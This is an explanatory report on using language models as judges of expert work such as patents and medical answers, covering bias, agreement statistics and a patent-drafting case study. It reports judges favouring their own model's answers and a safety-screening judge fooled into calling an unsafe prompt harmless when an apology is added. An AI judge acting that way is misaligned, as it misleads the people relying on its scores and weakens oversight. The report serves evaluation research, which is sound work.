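# Language models as judges of expert work, and whether they agree with experts for valid reasons

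## What a model judge does, and what it means to agree for valid reasons

A model judge is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, used to score a piece of work or pick the better of two. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. It began as a way to compare chatbots without paying people to read thousands of answers. People now also use it for work that trained professionals normally assess, such as patent drafts, medical advice, peer reviews, business pitches and critical essays. A model needs a minute or so to read a patent draft that may take an attorney hours to read closely.

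Anyone who wants to rely on a model judge's scores has to know whether they match the experts' scores. People often skip the harder question of whether the judge and the expert give the same score because of the same things in the work.

### How a judge is set up

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, follow an earlier survey in describing the parts of a judge. The model receives the work and the criteria, sometimes with a reference answer (a correct or exemplary answer for comparison). The criteria are usually a rubric, which is a written list that often describes what earns each score. Whoever sets up the judge decides whether the model sees one piece of work at a time, two side by side, or a whole list. The model returns a score, a ranking or a label, usually with a rationale (a written explanation) and sometimes with suggestions for improvement.

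*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, used a language model to judge draft patent applications. The model read each complete draft and gave it a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on five dimensions: the strength of the claims, the technical disclosure, the figures, readiness for filing, and how well the application would stand up to examination at the patent office. It scored every draft five separate times, and the researchers averaged the results. It also wrote a critique, which the drafting system used to revise the draft.

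Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used a different setup for medicine in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They gave each judge eight answers to a doctor's question at once, with a prompt that began by telling the model it was an expert US physician. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked all eight by overall clinical judgment. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

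Comparing works in pairs quickly becomes impractical as their number grows, since 10 drafts make 45 pairs and 100 drafts make 4,950. Scoring each work on its own avoids this, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

### Why a good record on chat answers does not carry over

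That 2023 paper popularized the method, largely through its result on how often GPT-4 agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, in categories such as writing, roleplay, math and coding, and collected answers from six chatbots. They compared the verdicts of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, with about 3,000 votes from 58 human labelers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human picked the same answer 85% of the time, and two humans did so 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%.

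GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This was a real finding in 2023, but it is weak evidence about expert work for several reasons.

The labelers were mostly graduate students. Zheng and colleagues counted them as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers, which is surely enough for judging a travel post about Hawaii. The labelers gave a single overall verdict that combined accuracy, relevance and creativity. Many of the comparisons were also easy. Agreement rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar strength to nearly 100% for chatbots far apart in strength, and the six chatbots included LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in conversation. Drafts by competing professionals probably differ less in quality.

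GPT-4 did badly when the verdict depended on a fact. In 14 of 20 trials on math questions, it accepted a wrong answer. The failures fell to 3 in 20 when the prompt included GPT-4's own independently worked solution. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so the rate is out of date, but it is still instructive that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve when asked separately.

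Some of the 85% agreement may also have been possible without reading the answers for content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Given the same pairs of answers, these predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in Zheng and colleagues' data, where guessing would match 50%. GPT-4 did better, but its lead over these predictors is smaller than its lead over guessing. Raw percentages also include agreement that would occur by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculate that 85% on this benchmark corresponds to roughly 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

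Expert work is also hard to judge because its quality has several dimensions, and the same piece can be strong on one and weak on another. A patent's claims set the legal boundary of the invention, the written description has to support them, and the figures have to show what the description discloses. When Koike-Akino and colleagues compared their judge with one patent attorney on 22 drafts, the overall correlation was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. The two largely agreed about which drafts had better figures (0.83) but hardly agreed about which had stronger claims (0.10), even though the judge's average claim score was almost identical to the attorney's.

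Defects can also be invisible to a reader from outside the field. Ansari and colleagues note that a medical answer can sound confident and correct and still be incomplete. A reader will notice a missing warning about a drug interaction only if they already know it belongs there. Some of the facts needed to judge a text are also not in it. For example, whether an invention is new depends on what other people published earlier, which a reader can't learn from the draft.

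### Three questions about one patent draft

In an invented example, a company drafts a patent application for a battery pack. The prose is clean, the terms are consistent and the figures match the text. The central claim, however, wrongly attributes the pack's greater charge storage to wiring its cells in series. Wiring cells in series raises the voltage but not the charge capacity, which increases when they are wired in parallel. An electrical engineer would see the mistake in seconds, but most other readers would miss it.

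If a model judge scores the same draft five times and gives it 8 out of 10 each time, the judge is reliable, at least on that draft. This check is inexpensive and requires no expert, which may be why people run it so often.

Agreement is how closely the judge's verdicts match the experts' on the same items. Suppose the judge and the experts each accept or reject the same 40 drafts. The experts accept the 20 whose engineering is right. The judge's users don't know that it judges only by how polished the writing is. Careful engineers tend to write carefully, so 18 of the sound drafts are polished and 18 of the unsound ones are clumsy. The other two sound drafts are clumsy, and the other two unsound ones, including the battery pack draft, are polished. The judge therefore matches the experts on 36 of 40 drafts, or 90%.

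The judge's grounds are the features of the work that determine its score. We can find them by changing one feature and leaving the others alone. Suppose someone changes "series" to "parallel" in the battery claim, fixes whatever depends on it, and keeps the style the same. The experts switch from reject to accept, but the judge's verdict stays the same because the polish has not changed. If someone instead roughens the prose of a sound draft without changing the engineering, the judge changes its verdict and the experts do not.

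This judge is reliable and agrees with experts 90% of the time, but it has no valid grounds for any of its verdicts. That agreement is good enough as long as well-written drafts also tend to be well engineered. Suppose the company starts drafting with a language model, and all 40 drafts in the next batch are polished but 20 are wrong. The judge accepts all of them, and agreement falls to 50%. Its scores are as consistent as before, so rerunning it would not reveal the problem. Using the judge's feedback to revise drafts could also weaken the link between good writing and good engineering, because the revisions would add the polish that the judge rewards.

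Asked to explain its verdict, the judge may well write that the claims are technically sound, but this does not settle the matter either. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *PRIMEAPE* that the rationales of twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually made a coherent case even for verdicts that people had rejected.

### Reliability, validity and what correlation can show

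Chehbouni and colleagues describe the errors of model judges using two terms from measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with turning abstract concepts into numbers. Random error, where the same procedure gives different results on different days, is a failure of reliability. Systematic error, where the procedure is off in the same direction every time, is a failure of validity, because the scores do not reflect what they are supposed to measure. Averaging a judge's scores over five runs reduces random error but not systematic error.

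Chehbouni and colleagues object that research on judges has relied on just two of the several components of validity. One is convergent validity, which means that a new measure correlates with an established one. For judges, the established measure is nearly always a set of human scores, so the evidence can be no better than those scores. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of news summaries. The original annotators saw five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked model judges for scores on other scales, one summary at a time or in pairs, and one group did not define fluency. Any correlation between the human and model scores is therefore partly a correlation between answers to different questions.

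The other is face validity, which means only that the output looks plausible. Rationales are very good at making it look so. Judges tend to lack discriminant validity, the assurance that the scores are not picking up something else. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work on judges that screen text for safety, where adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could change the verdict to harmless, much as polish could sway the judge in the battery example.

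*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper that collects results on models since replaced by newer ones. Convergent evidence is also worth more than its argument may suggest, provided that the human scores are sound and the test items resemble the work to come. But the distinction does not depend on how good the models are, and it still appears in newer studies. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for both properties in spring 2026. Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts most consistently (0.992 out of 1), but it also had one of the strongest tendencies to favor an answer because of its position on the page.

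Agreement among several judges can mislead in the same way. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three model judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another far more than the humans did (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale), yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Some of that weakness must come from the humans, because an average of scores from people who barely agree is unreliable. Still, the judges may agree with one another only because the models share the same tendencies.

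### The familiar biases, and what they leave out

Researchers have cataloged several of these habits. Order bias is a preference for work because of where it appears, usually first. Length bias is a preference for longer work, whether or not the extra words add anything. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate text from its own model or a closely related one more highly than other graders do. Zheng and colleagues described all three in 2023, though they had too little data to be sure of self-preference. Judges can also favor formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and one in plain prose. Four strongly preferred the formatted version, choosing it much more often than two human readers did. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to neutral.

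Order bias has shrunk in the stronger models. Norman and colleagues found almost none in Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But MiniMax-M2.7, the strongest or nearly the strongest of the eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

The evidence on length bias conflicts. Norman and colleagues, using one set of instructions, found that length had almost no effect on any of 21 judges. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length and found that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight, but longer medical answers may be more complete. It is safest to assume that length bias varies with the judge and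 the task, so each new set-up needs its own check.

Self-preference appears in current models as well. All eight of Ansari and colleagues' judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked those same answers, even though the judges were not told which model wrote each one. The average gap was 1.22 places, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was nearly three. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known which rankings were more accurate. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that on a controlled task, where judges scored selections instead of generated prose, self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose work they were scoring. Both results would make sense if judges respond to a familiar style, which is present in prose but not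 in a bare selection.

A judge could have none of these biases and still accept the battery pack. Tests for bias change something that should not matter and check that the verdict stays the same. Chen and colleagues point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading would pass all such tests. They therefore also tested whether verdicts on scientific claims change when they should. Some of their edits kept the meaning, such as reordering clauses. Others made the claim go beyond its evidence, such as deleting a "may" or extending a result from one population to a wider one. Three people who did not know which version was edited decided whether the meaning had changed.

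The seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1%. Deleted hedges were the hardest to catch, at 21.0% on average, although the difference between "improves" and "may improve" can be what specialists are disputing. Most of these judges were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may well do better. A judge may also detect a change that is too slight to alter its score. Someone setting up a judge for patents or essays could easily run the same test with a few dozen expert-confirmed edits.

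## Choosing the experts and measuring agreement with them

The choice of people to compare a judge with can matter more than the choice of model. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had scored the same summaries. These came from SummEval, the collection described earlier, in which 16 systems each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored them too. Averaged over the four criteria, its scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

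The crowdworkers agreed with one another too well to have been careless. One crowdworker's scores correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts did no better than the judge at predicting the crowd's scores, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. The experts and the crowdworkers seem to have measured different things, each quite consistently. The system that wrote the summary accounted for between 18% and 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowd's scores did vary with the article being summarized.

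Using a larger judge did not close the gap. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 32-billion-parameter one, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never passed about 0.05. These results come from one dataset and one family of models from 2024, and Narayanan does not claim that either group was right. But professional translators and crowdworkers have also ranked machine translation systems quite differently. Reporting that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little without specifying which humans.

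For specialized work, the obvious experts are people who do that work. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, who averaged about 10 and 15 years in their professions, respectively. The researchers wrote 25 questions for each field, on topics such as food allergies or anxiety, and showed the experts and a model judge the same two answers to each. The experts and the judge preferred the same answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where guessing would give 50%. Judges have improved a great deal since October 2024, so these figures are out of date, but the design is still good. The experts explained their choices and also answered narrower questions, such as which reply was more accurate or showed more empathy. Agreement varied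 across these narrower questions.

"Expert" can still be too broad a label. For the battery patent, an engineer could say whether the pack would work, an attorney whether the claims are broad enough to be worth having, and a patent examiner whether the invention is new. All three are experts, but their scores might correlate poorly. It makes sense to measure the model's agreement with whoever would make the decision if the model weren't used.

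### What to record

It is best for at least three experts to score each piece of work separately on each criterion, with a short reason for each score. The experts should not see one another's scores or the judge's score, or know who or what produced the work.

SummEval shows why experts should give their first scores without seeing anyone else's. Its experts worked in two rounds and could see their colleagues' first scores during the second. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may come from experts correcting mistakes, and some surely comes from experts moving toward their colleagues' scores. Discussion helps settle a final verdict, but agreement after discussion overstates how closely experts agree when they work alone, so both sets of scores are worth keeping.

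Separate criteria matter because a judge can be good at one and poor at another, and a single overall score would hide the difference. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on photographs of skin lesions. The models were an acceptable substitute for the student raters on questions about color, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The experts' reasons are needed later to check whether the judge and the experts reached the same score on the same grounds.

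Calderon and colleagues also recommend publishing who the experts were, how they were trained and what instructions they received. Each score should carry an anonymous label for the person who gave it, so that readers can check whether a low score reflects the work or a grader who scores harshly in general. The works should resemble those the model will judge, and preferably be unpublished, since a model may have been trained on a public test set and its scores.

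### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict:

percentage agreement = matching verdicts ÷ all verdicts

Suppose an expert and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 drafts. The expert passes 80, and the judge passes 85, including 72 of those 80.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
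| Expert fails | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 72 passes and 7 failures, or 79%. But two people who pass most drafts will often agree by luck. If the judge had passed 85% of drafts at random, both would have passed 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of them and both would have failed 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. Chance alone would therefore give 71%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

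kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.79 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 0.28. It is so low because the judge passed 13 of the 20 drafts that the expert rejected, as the table shows. A judge that passed every draft without reading it would reach 80% agreement, slightly more than this judge's 79%, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa gives the same weight to passing a bad draft and failing a good one, although one of these mistakes usually does far more harm. It also depends on how common each verdict is. A judge that is right about 90% of good drafts and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the drafts are good, but only 0.43 if 95% are good. For pass-or-fail decisions, it is best to publish all four counts: good drafts passed, good drafts failed, bad drafts passed and bad drafts failed.

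In their June 2026 study, Norman and colleagues corrected for chance agreement in about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges on three sets of paired answers. On the chat answers that Zheng and colleagues gathered in 2023, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51.

Chance agreement cannot explain all of that gap. A judge of these answers can choose either one or call a tie, so Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. Raw agreement of 83% would then give a kappa of about 0.75, well above anything they found. The likely reason is that their raw figures leave out pairs that the human labeler called a tie, while kappa includes them. Their typical judge's kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted.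 On RewardBench, where every pair has a better answer, the gap averaged about 10 points, roughly what the kappa formula predicts. The warning about raw percentages therefore holds, but much of the larger gap probably comes from the treatment of ties.

The same study also found that a judge's rank can change greatly from one dataset to another, which may matter more to someone choosing a judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on the chat answers and 20th on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The judges' kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on the chat answers, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so some models might score higher in ordinary use. Even so, a judge's rank on someone else's data is a poor guide to its rank on patents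 or essays.

### Scores on a scale

A judge can rank work correctly and still give the wrong numerical scores. Suppose an expert gives five drafts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10. A lenient judge gives them 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A flat judge gives every draft 5.

The lenient judge ranks the drafts perfectly but scores each one 3 points too high, which is an error of calibration, the level of its scores. The flat judge gives every draft a 5, which is also the expert's average, so it has no average bias but doesn't separate better drafts from worse ones. Which judge appears to agree more with the expert depends on the statistic used.

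| | Lenient judge | Flat judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | +3 | 0 |
| Average distance from the expert | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | undefined |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.36 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Correlation ignores calibration entirely. It is undefined for the flat judge because there is no variation in its scores to compare with anything.

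The intraclass correlation comes in several forms. All of them start from a table with a row for each work and a column for each grader, and split the variation in the scores into three parts. One part is the variation between works (call its mean square W), another is the variation between graders (G), and the rest is error (E). For n works and k graders, two common forms are:

consistency = (W − E) ÷ (W + (k − 1)E)

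absolute agreement = (W − E) ÷ (W + (k − 1)E + k(G − E)/n)

For the lenient judge and the expert, W is 5, G is 22.5 and E is 0. Consistency is therefore 5 ÷ 5 = 1. Absolute agreement is lower, at 5 ÷ (5 + 9) = 0.36, because it counts the 3-point difference as disagreement. An intraclass correlation is hard to interpret if the researcher does not name the form. Both forms also fall when the works are similar in quality, even if the graders' errors are no larger.

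Krippendorff's alpha compares two amounts of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between scores for the same work. Expected disagreement is the average difference between scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of which work they belong to. The researcher decides how to count a difference. Any mismatch between pass and fail counts as 1, while gaps between numerical scores are usually squared, as in the table. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing scores, so it suits panels in which no one grades every work. But it combines poor ranking and poor calibration in one number, and in this example the useless flat judge scores slightly higher than the lenient one.

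Subtracting 3 from each of the lenient judge's scores easily corrects them, but no adjustment can rescue the flat judge's scores. In practice, the correction should be estimated on one set of drafts and checked on another. The correction fails at the top of the scale, where the lenient judge would have to give 10 to every draft the expert scored 7 or above. The patent judge described earlier had much the same problem as the flat judge when it scored claims. A report on a judge therefore needs, at a minimum, one figure for ranking and another for average bias.

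### The expert ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, so a judge cannot match all of them perfectly. The experts' agreement with one another, called the expert ceiling, is a benchmark for the judge's agreement with them. A judge that correlates 0.55 with experts is doing well if the experts correlate 0.60 with one another, but badly if they correlate 0.90.

One way to estimate the ceiling is to compare every pair of experts and average the results. Another is to hold out one expert at a time, compare that person with the average of the others, and average over the experts. The two methods give different answers, and using one for the judge and the other for the experts can make the judge seem better than people.

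Suppose any two experts' scores correlate 0.50 because each expert makes independent errors. A fourth expert, no better than the rest, would correlate more highly with the average of the other three, because averaging cancels some of their errors. That correlation would be 0.50 ÷ √((1 + 2 × 0.50) ÷ 3), or about 0.61. A model that also correlated 0.61 with the average might seem to have beaten the experts if this were compared with the 0.50 between pairs of experts, but it would only have done as well as one more expert.

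*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) checked three studies of software work for this mistake. In one, GPT-4 and six volunteers scored how well 400 notes on changes to computer code explained the reason for each change. He, Shan and colleagues used the median of the volunteers' six scores as the pooled label, a single score that stands for the whole panel. GPT-4's agreement with this label, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75, while the volunteers' agreement with one another was 0.69. When they instead compared each volunteer with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.78, slightly higher than GPT-4's.

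GPT-4's apparent advantage was larger on the half of the notes that the volunteers disagreed about, where it scored 0.63 against their 0.40. The held-out comparison raised the volunteers' score to 0.57, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Holding people out does not always remove the problem. Three raters disagreed about the accuracy and completeness of some code summaries. On these summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.41 to 0.45, while a held-out human's was close to zero. But the researchers had picked the summaries because of that disagreement, which guaranteed a low human figure. To measure this effect, He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used only the other two to pick the disputed summaries. The rater acting as judge then appeared to beat the other humans by 0.39 to 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo's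 lead on the same summaries was 0.26 to 0.30.

Newer models gave broadly similar results. He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same three tasks, and over all items each scored below the held-out humans on every criterion. On the reasons for code changes, they scored 0.60 to 0.64, also below GPT-4's 0.75. The researchers reused the original studies' prompts word for word, and prompts that suited GPT-4 may not suit newer models. Some of the human raters were students, so the humans are a reference point and not necessarily the better judges.

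To compare many judges, He and colleagues propose a single score on which 0 means the judge is no closer to the human raters' scores than random scoring, and 1 means it is as close as the raters are to one another. Items count for more when the raters agree on them. If three raters all score an item 5, random scores from 1 to 5 would miss by 2 points on average and the raters differ by 0, so the item gets a weight of 2. An item with scores of 4, 4 and 3 gets a weight of 0.67. An item with scores of 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight, because its raters differ from one another by more than random scores would differ from theirs. A judge that gives the first two items 4 each gets an overall score of 0.60. A score above 1 would show only that the judge is closer to the raters than they are to one another, not that its scores are right.

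There is also a limit on how well any grader can match a panel, because the panel's average still contains some error. In Narayanan's data, one expert's coherence scores had a reliability of 0.56, where 1 would mean no random error. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of three such scores:

3 × 0.56 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 0.79

Even a perfect judge could be expected to reach a correlation of at most 0.89 with that average, which is the square root of 0.79. A single expert compared with the other two reached 0.72, and the Qwen judge reached 0.57. These SummEval experts appear to have seen one another's scores, so the figures for people are probably too high.

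### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a language model judge is good enough to replace an expert, which a ceiling alone does not settle. The test needs at least three experts and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. For example, three attorneys and a model judge could score the same 100 patent drafts.

1. Set aside the first attorney's scores. For each draft, measure how close the judge's score is to the other two attorneys' scores, and how close the first attorney's score is to them. For numerical scores, closeness depends on the squared differences, and for verdicts such as pass or fail, on the share that match.
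2. Count the drafts on which the judge is at least as close as the first attorney, and those on which the attorney is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both. Say the judge gets 75 and the attorney 80.
3. Allow the judge a margin because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With a margin of 0.2, the judge's 0.75 has to beat 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.
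4. Use a paired t-test to check that the judge clears this bar by more than luck would explain. Here the probability of so good a result from a judge exactly at the bar is about 0.014.
5. Repeat the comparison for the other two attorneys, then correct for having run three tests. If all three give the same result, each probability has to be below about 0.027, and 0.014 is.
6. Work out the share of attorneys against whom the judge succeeded. If it is at least half, the judge passes.

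With only 60 drafts and the same proportions, the probability would be about 0.045, and the judge would fail. An adequate judge is more likely to pass when the test uses more drafts.

The margin allowed the judge in this example to pass even though the attorneys were closer to their colleagues slightly more often than the judge was. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. Researchers should therefore fix the margin before anyone sees the results. Calderon and colleagues say it can reflect the harm mistakes could do as well as the cost of experts. For a patent or a diagnosis, that argues for a margin below 0.2.

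Passing this test also doesn't show why the judge reached its verdicts. If three experts had given identical verdicts on the 40 drafts in the earlier battery example, the judge that looked only at polish would have passed with the margin set at 0.2.

A judge can also pass by repeating the experts' most common score. SummEval's experts gave the top score of 5 for consistency 89% of the time, so a judge that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral 7B, a small model, did pass on consistency by giving mostly 5s, although its scores across the dataset correlated only 0.12 with the experts'. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare scores.

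Many organizations have only one suitable expert. The test can then compare how closely the judge and several non-experts match that expert's scores. The result shows whether the judge is a better stand-in than, say, a junior colleague, but not whether it is as good as a second expert. The test is also easy to pass if the non-experts are weak.

The original test also requires the same people to score every item, which is difficult when each item takes hours. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human scores for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and checks how much the panel's agreement changes. It repeats this many times with different samples. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than a tenth. If the experts' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so disagreement may rise to 0.44 and alpha may fall to 0.56.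 About 100 items were often sufficient.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 35% of the tested combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 47% when each judge could use whichever prompt worked best, though trying several prompts gives a judge more chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. No judge passed on a set of persuasiveness ratings, which is a reason for caution about using models to judge business pitches.

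Omar and colleagues checked the test on one image dataset that had known correct answers. The test passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in simulations even random scores began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement that low may come from a vague rubric, unsuitable graders, or experts who disagree for good reason.

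### Single works and whole systems

All these statistics can measure agreement on single works (the item level) or on the average scores of whole systems or authors (the system level). The two levels can give very different results. Suppose a company tries three drafting tools on three inventions each, and an expert and a judge each score all nine drafts.

| Tool | Expert's scores | Judge's scores | Average from each |
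|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 |
| B | 4, 6, 8 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 |
| C | 5, 7, 9 | 9, 7, 5 | 7 |

At the system level the agreement is perfect, since the judge and the expert give every tool the same average. At the item level the correlation across the nine drafts is −0.26, and within each tool the judge ranks the drafts in the reverse of the expert's order. The example is extreme, but Song and colleagues, whose work on domain knowledge this report discusses later, found a gap between the two levels in practice. Averages usually agree better than single scores because errors on individual works partly cancel out. A judge can also easily rank a small number of systems perfectly by luck, since a random ranking of three tools is correct one time in six.

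Conversely, a judge might rank the drafts within each tool correctly but add 3 points to every draft from tool A, perhaps because it is biased toward the style of a related model. Tool A, which the expert put last, would then tie with tool C for first place. Averaging more drafts would not help, because the same error affects all of tool A's scores.

The company could use the judge in the table to choose a tool, but not to decide which of a tool's three drafts needs an attorney's attention, because the judge gives its highest score to the draft the expert considers worst.

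## How judges compare with experts on patents and legal writing

In September 2026, Koike-Akino and colleagues published a comparison of the patent judge described earlier with experts, draft by draft and on separate criteria. There is less evidence on other legal work, and some of it conflicts with the patent findings.

### One attorney and 22 drafts

Several AI systems, most of them running GPT-5.6 Sol, and one skilled human drafter turned ten scientific reports into more than 100 patent drafts. The judge had detailed professional instructions to read the whole draft, inspect every figure, find support in the description for each important element of the claims, and consider the prior art (earlier patents and publications that might show the invention is not new). It had to finish this analysis before scoring. The instructions also included a warning against inferring quality from polish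 and a description of each score. For example, a 7 meant a generally solid draft and a 4 meant significant deficiencies.

Koike-Akino and colleagues do not name the model they used as the judge. If it was an OpenAI model, like those that wrote most of the drafts, self-preference could have raised some scores.

The patent attorney, who was not the human drafter, scored 22 of the drafts. The table compares those scores with the average of the judge's five runs.

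| Dimension | Correlation | Rank correlation | Average bias | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure quality | 0.83 | 0.69 | +2.61 | 2.61 |
| Disclosure strength | 0.62 | 0.53 | +3.41 | 3.41 |
| Filing readiness | 0.21 | 0.12 | +1.57 | 1.57 |
| Claim strength | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.06 | 0.32 |
| Prosecution resilience | 0.04 | 0.08 | +1.58 | 1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.51 | +1.85 | 1.85 |

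Disclosure strength includes how well the description supports the claims, and prosecution resilience is how well the application would stand up to examination.

On every dimension except claim strength, the average distance equals the average bias, so the judge almost never gave a draft a lower score than the attorney did. A draft that the attorney gave 4 for disclosure would typically get about 7 from the judge, which moves it from "significant deficiencies" to "generally solid". The attorney may have been a strict grader, and subtracting a constant from the judge's scores would remove much of the difference.

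Claim strength has the opposite problem. The judge's average matched the expert's, but its scores were nearly useless for ranking, as with the flat judge in the earlier example. This can happen even when a judge's scores vary. Suppose an attorney gives four sets of claims 5, 6, 6 and 7, and a judge gives them 6, 5, 7 and 6. The judge's errors cancel out, so both average 6, but the correlation between their scores is zero.

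The overall correlation of 0.72 doesn't show this because the overall score is the average of the five dimensions, and the dimensions on which drafts differ most influence it most. The correlation therefore probably reflects figures and disclosure far more than claims. The rank correlation is lower, at 0.51, which suggests that a few drafts with unusually high or low scores also raised the 0.72.

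### Could a narrow range explain the weak correlations?

When all the drafts are about equally good, even a competent judge will struggle to rank them as an expert does. Koike-Akino and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but it probably applies to their claim-strength scores. If two sets of scores varied widely and were almost unrelated, they would often be far apart, but these differed by only 0.32 points on average.

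The variance of the difference between two sets of scores makes the point more exactly:

variance of difference = J² + A² − 2rJA

J and A are the standard deviations of the judge's and the attorney's scores, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the differences between the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an average distance of 0.32 implies that the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.4. Because r is 0.10, neither J nor A can be much above 0.4 on a ten-point scale. An attorney who used whole numbers would get that spread by giving about four drafts in five the same score and the rest one point more. The judge's scores usually varied by up to half a point between runs, so some of the small differences left after averaging were probably random.

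A narrow range does not rescue the judge, however. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be if the attorney's scores were spread u times as widely and the judge's errors stayed the same size:

corrected correlation = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Doubling the spread would raise 0.10 only to 0.20, and quadrupling it would give 0.37. The judge's scores would still track the attorney's much less closely on claims than they did on figures. The published averages constrain the spread less tightly for prosecution resilience and filing readiness.

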